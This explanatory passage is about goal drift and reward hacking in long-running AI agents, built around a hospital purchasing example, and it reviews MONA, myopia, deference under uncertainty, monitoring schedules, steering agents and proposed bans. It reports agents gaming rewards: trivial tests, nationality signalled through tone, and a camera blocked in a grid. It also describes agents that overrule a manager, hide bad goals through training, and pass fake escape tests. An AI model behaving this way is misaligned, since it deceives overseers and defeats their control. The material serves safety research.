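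He estimated about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. He expects it to last longer where experts disagree about what good work looks like and checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the job. For example, a plan to rely on one supplier for the next five years is much harder to verify than a count of saline bags. Companies will probably first fix the failures they can measure, so an agent that has stopped miscounting bags may still oversell its plans.

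## Ways to limit drift and catch it sooner

In its first week, the purchasing agent designs the form it will use to report shortages for the rest of the run. Reviewers would give 8 points to a thorough form and 7 to one that covers only the central store. The later reports would earn 20 points in total on the thorough form but 30 on the narrow one, because the narrow form hides shortages on the wards. An agent trained on the sum of its rewards learns to choose the narrow form, for 37 points instead of 28, while one trained only on the score for the form itself learns to choose the thorough form.

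### Training on one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way through several actions that would not be enough separately. Choosing the narrow form and then filling it in is an example. The method removes the incentive to set up such a scheme, even one that nobody would have noticed.

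An agent trained only on immediate rewards could be very short-sighted, so an overseer supplies the foresight. Before seeing any results, the overseer judges how useful an action will be later and expresses this as an approval reward, rᴬ. Training then favours the action with the highest

r(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

whereas ordinary training adds the expected rewards of all later steps. The agent can still learn to prepare for the winter, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to win approval for the present step, so it might still learn to oversell the form to the manager.

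Approval resembles the values in the three-state example, which caused trouble over a long horizon but not over a single step. An agent that received V* as a reward at every step stayed in the intermediate state forever. An agent that optimizes one step at a time compares 19.81 for moving to the goal with 18.63 for staying, so it moves on.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming task, then code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, so its code scored well but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The agent trained with MONA wrote better code, despite a lower measured score.

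In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality did not catch this. Training with MONA produced an agent that ignored nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

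The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the result was much the same. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but the monitor may not have caused the model to hide them.

The third setting was a grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and got rewarded for pushing in both. A one-step agent with accurate approval did the task as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but the cheating returned if the horizon was too long. In a real task, nobody would know in advance how long is too long.

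The overseer must also avoid using outcomes to score the agent's actions. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hidden signals returned. This restriction has a serious drawback, because a manager who cannot use results has to rely on her own forecast, and forecasts over 200 days are often poor.

An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that people don't understand. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts took for a blunder and later admired, and an agent trained for human approval would probably never learn such a move. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either, such as writing code that contains the expected answers. If the purchasing agent planned a whole month in one step, it would have many opportunities to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for agents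 whose failures people can no longer detect. They don't recommend it for current systems, for which they would try better monitoring first.

### Agents that look ahead anyway

Training an agent on single steps does not guarantee that it will care only about single steps, because the goal it learns can differ from the one it was rewarded for. *Open Problems with Myopia* also describes cases where even a truly short-sighted agent acts as if it cared about the future.

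Suppose a button gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it, but it will refrain if it assumes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refraining gives it 0. Refraining is worrying because an agent that hides a bad goal during training also gives up reward now for a benefit later.

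Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose instead that the button takes ten points from every agent that is past step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If p is the chance that it is past step 1,000, pressing the button has an expected value of 1 − 10p points, so the agent won't press it once p exceeds 10 per cent.

These are thought experiments, and one commenter expects common training methods to teach agents to press the button if training includes similar situations. A simpler problem seems more likely for a purchasing agent built on a language model: it would take its horizon from the hospital's 200-day instructions.

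Physical isolation could enforce a short horizon more firmly. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy in September 2024, the computer scientist Michael Cohen described an agent that talks to one person in a sealed room. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may understand the outside world, but nothing that happens there can affect its reward for the episode. Cohen concedes that such an agent could not interact quickly with the economy. For example, a hospital could consult it about purchasing strategy but could not have it place each morning's orders.

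### Whether short-horizon systems are enough

These safeguards will not last if people need agents with long-term goals for important work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his report *Scheming AIs* that much AI safety research does not need such agents. Systems could write papers, run short experiments, look for bugs and attempt short security tests, with people and other systems judging the results soon afterwards.

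He extends the argument to some long tasks. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but do not know how. You ask an AI system for the next step, and its only goal is a high rating from you for that step. If you can recognize a good step, the system's best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the billion, and it never needs a year-long goal of its own. Similarly, the purchasing manager might be able to approve a good contract she could not have negotiated.

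The argument depends on her being able to recognize a good contract. If she can't, Carlsmith expects the system to give her plans that look good and fail, which is still better than plans to take control. Greenblatt's experience with hard-to-check projects, which are common in safety research, suggests that this would happen often. Carlsmith himself raises other objections. Developers may be unable to keep a system's goals short-term, somebody could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one, and companies may find it cheaper to train long-term agents directly.

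Carlsmith also points out that ordinary safety training already pushes models towards long-term concerns. For example, a developer wants a model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. He thinks people may well train long-horizon agents even where they don't have to. His case therefore supports using short-horizon systems where checking is easy, but it gives little reason to expect everybody to do so.

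### An agent that is unsure what people want

Some safeguards leave the horizon alone and change how certain the agent is about its goal. Suppose the agent is considering a cut in the saline stock. With probability p the hospital would welcome the cut, which would then be worth 1,000 euros to it. Otherwise the cut would do 4,000 euros' worth of harm. Asking the manager costs 50 euros of her time, and for now assume that she always answers correctly. The agent's options are worth

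acting alone: 1,000p − 4,000(1 − p)

asking first: 1,000p − 50

and doing nothing is worth 0. At p = 90 per cent, acting alone is worth 500 euros and asking is worth 850, so the agent asks. It does so because she might stop it from making a mistake, and nobody has to give it a separate rule about obedience. An agent that treats its reward as evidence, as in inverse reward design, could reason this way about any purchase.

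The incentive to ask disappears once 4,000(1 − p) falls below 50, which happens when the agent is more than 98.75 per cent sure. If its confidence is justified, the hospital wants it to stop asking, since constant questions waste the manager's time. But the agent may become confident for bad reasons. Suppose it starts at even odds and believes that the manager is twice as likely to approve a cut if she wants lower stocks. After seven approvals, it is 99.2 per cent sure and stops asking. If she was really approving everything late on Fridays without reading it, the approvals gave the agent no evidence of what she wanted. It will not discover the mistake from her later answers, because it has stopped asking.

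The agent's decision also depends on how reliable it thinks the manager is. If it thinks she gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, then at p = 90 per cent asking her is worth only 460 euros, while acting alone is worth 500. It will therefore overrule her even if she is always right. It would do the same if she really were that careless, so deference can fail without any mistake by the agent.

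One partial remedy is for the agent to assume that people can change their minds. If it assumes a 0.1 per cent chance each week that the hospital has stopped welcoming the cut, its confidence would fall below the threshold five weeks after those seven approvals, and it would ask again. This calculation assumes that the agent uses explicit probabilities. A language model told to "ask when unsure" only approximates it, and may be more or less confident than it should be.

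### Restating the goal and keeping it out of reach

Lost instructions are simple to restore. Chen's agents stopped breaking a rule when he put it back into the summary. The harness could therefore keep the hospital's instructions in a file that the agent can't edit and context compaction doesn't change, and insert them before every action. The instructions take up only 200 tokens of context if the harness deletes the previous copy each time. If it adds a copy every day without deleting the old ones, a context of 100,000 tokens fills up on day 59 instead of day 67.

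A protected file helps only if it contains the right instructions. The manager's spending limit arrived in a message on day 3, so somebody has to decide to add it to the file. The agent could leave it out if the decision is the agent's, but if any message can add a rule, so can a supplier's catalogue. It is probably safest for the manager to make the entries herself, though she will sometimes forget.

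Restating a goal helps much less when the agent can already see it, as with the programming agents that broke the rules in their system prompts. Locking a file can also keep a product code in place after it has gone out of date.

Scheduled confirmation deals with that last problem. Every few weeks, the manager would read the stored goal and confirm or amend it. To help her avoid approving it without scrutiny, the agent could show her the standing orders it still holds and the decisions that depended most on each instruction, such as the cut to ten days of saline. If she does not respond, the agent could continue with routine orders and postpone anything it cannot undo. These reviews also let her make legitimate changes, such as replacing the 30-day rule after signing a contract for overnight delivery.

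### How often to check

Suppose the manager checks every τ days, and a check detects existing drift with probability q. Drift that starts at a random time lasts τ/2 days on average before the next check, and every missed check adds τ days. The average length of undetected drift is therefore

τ/2 + τ(1 − q)/q = τ(1/q − 1/2)

If checks are ten days apart and never miss, a drift goes undetected for 5 days on average and 10 at most. If they miss half the time, the average rises to 15 days and there is no maximum. About 3 per cent of drifts then go undetected through five checks.

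Now let a check cost c, let drift start with probability λ each day, and let each day of drift cost the hospital h. As long as drift is rare, the total daily cost is about

c/τ + λhτ(1/q − 1/2)

and it is lowest when

τ = √( c / (λh(1/q − 1/2)) )

If a perfect check costs 100 euros, drift starts once every 200 days on average, and each day of drift costs 400 euros, the hospital pays the following amounts:

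| Days between checks | Checks, euros a day | Drift, euros a day | Total over 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 20,200 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 5,000 |

The best interval between checks is ten days, but checking every five or twenty days would increase the total loss by only a quarter. This leeway helps because nobody knows how often a new agent drifts. The best checking frequency rises with the square root of the harm from drift, so drift that is four times as harmful justifies checking only twice as often.

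If the checks miss half of all drift, the best interval drops to about six days and the total rises to about 6,900 euros. Paying twice as much per check for one that never misses drift, and checking every 14 days, would lower the total to about 5,700 euros. The hospital should therefore prefer careful checks to frequent ones, particularly if the manager is likely to approve without reading when checks are frequent.

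The formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the problem. If the manager reviews only new orders, she will miss a standing order for cheap tubing however often she looks. Noise also limits how quickly checks can find drift. The five-bag drift took about 49 days to show up in the order data, so checking those data daily would not reveal it in a day.

She could avoid the noise by giving a copy of the agent the same invented decisions at every check. Each case would state the price, the stock and the forecast, so if the answer on day 120 differed from the answer on day 20, a new forecast would be an unlikely cause. The copy should have the agent's current memory and context, because the drift may be there. A capable agent might still recognize the cases and repeat its earlier answers.

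### A second agent that watches the first

Software can check far more often than a manager. OpenAI's monitor, for example, reviews a whole trajectory as it develops. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a "steering agent" that also corrects the agent it watches. They use "goal drift" broadly, to mean a temporary subgoal crowding out the overall task. In their example, a search agent immediately finds the actress it needs, then makes three more searches about the same film.

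After each step, the steering agent quickly judges whether the next action is likely to affect the outcome. If so, it usually reasons at length and writes a short note, which the working agent sees for one action only. To train the steering agent, Shen and colleagues took situations from earlier runs, tried four different notes in each, and compared the results with runs that continued without a note. They did not change the working agent.

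The tests used seven sets of questions that require searching Wikipedia, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones. Without help, the working agent averaged 42.7. An untrained steering agent added 1.84 points and the trained one added 6.66, with an average of 0.93 notes per question. Using the same supervising model to plan beforehand or check the answer afterwards gave smaller gains, even with training. The gain from steering was 17.11 points at the highest frequency of notes.

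A quick judgement takes about 0.3 seconds, and a note takes about 30 seconds. At six steps per question, the usual setting adds about half a minute, and a note at every step would add about three minutes. These delays are small for a purchasing agent that orders once a day.

The results show that timely advice helps, but they do not measure drift. The steering agent used a stronger model than the one it supervised, and its notes could name the exact search to run, so some of the gain probably came from helping to answer the questions. This seems especially likely when it advised most often, since it was then close to doing the job itself. The steering agent also learned from the task score. If that score were the hospital's faulty formula, it would learn to push the purchasing agent back towards the faulty goal.

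Poor supervision can do harm. In a group of agents with different roles, an untrained steering agent that intervened at every handover lowered the score by 7.14 points and raised the number of steps from 9 to 24. After training, the same agent raised the score by 5.34 points. It also improved three working models that were not part of its training, by 6 to 16 points, so a hospital might be able to keep its supervisor when it replaces the purchasing agent. But these were all small models on short searches, and nobody has shown the same for a strong model over months of work.

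### Not building long-term planners

All these remedies assume that people can tell whether they work. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) doubt that people can do this for the most capable long-term planning agents. They propose that governments bar developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They define a long-term planning agent as any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long horizon.

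One argument starts with an agent trained to maximize its reward. People may at some point withhold that reward, so a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to deceive them or remove their control, if it has the opportunity. To test whether it would act on that incentive, developers must give it either a real opportunity, which is dangerous, or a fake one, which it may recognize. An agent that recognizes the test has a reason to behave well until it is released.

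Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent would escape control if it could, and it passes five tests that each offer a fake opportunity to escape. If such an agent would fall for each test half the time, five passes lower the chance to about 0.3 per cent. If it would fall for only one in a hundred, the chance is still 9.6 per cent. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen warns that years of successful tests on weaker agents would provide no evidence about agents able to see through the tests.

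He accepts that a ban would block some long-term planners that would be safe, even "magnificent", and he would relax it as the science improves. He would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects them to be no more capable than the people they imitate. Most current language models would not qualify, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning.

The purchasing agent, with its 200-day goal, arguably fits the definition too, but it is nowhere near capable of escaping control. The proposal therefore depends on a way to measure capability. Cohen suggests using a list of dangerous abilities and estimates of the computing power used in training, though he calls the estimates crude. *Position* (2025) objects that training compute misses agents that gain their ability from computation while they run, and proposes to regulate agents by how long a sequence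 of actions they carry out on their own. That would be easier to observe, but it would treat a weak agent that orders gloves for a year as more worrying than a highly capable one that needs only an hour.

Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) propose instead measuring how agentic a model is from its internal activity. Regulators could then set a limit for each field of use and an absolute limit across all fields. This would allow many useful agents that a ban would stop. However, probes of internal activity have so far been poor at recovering short plans, and regulators would need a measurement that stays accurate when companies train their models to score well on it.

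Another objection is that the argument is strongest for an agent that maximizes its reward over the long run, and ordinary training may not produce one. Barak and Edelman would add that such an agent gains little from planning far ahead in an unpredictable world. If they are right, though, a ban would sacrifice little, since short-horizon systems could do nearly all the same work. A ban would be a large sacrifice only if long-term planning is very valuable, and in that case the agents are also more likely to be dangerous.

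*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes an alternative to agents, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. If society builds powerful agents anyway, the same system could block their dangerous actions. Like OpenAI's monitor, it would have to judge whole sequences of actions as well as single ones.
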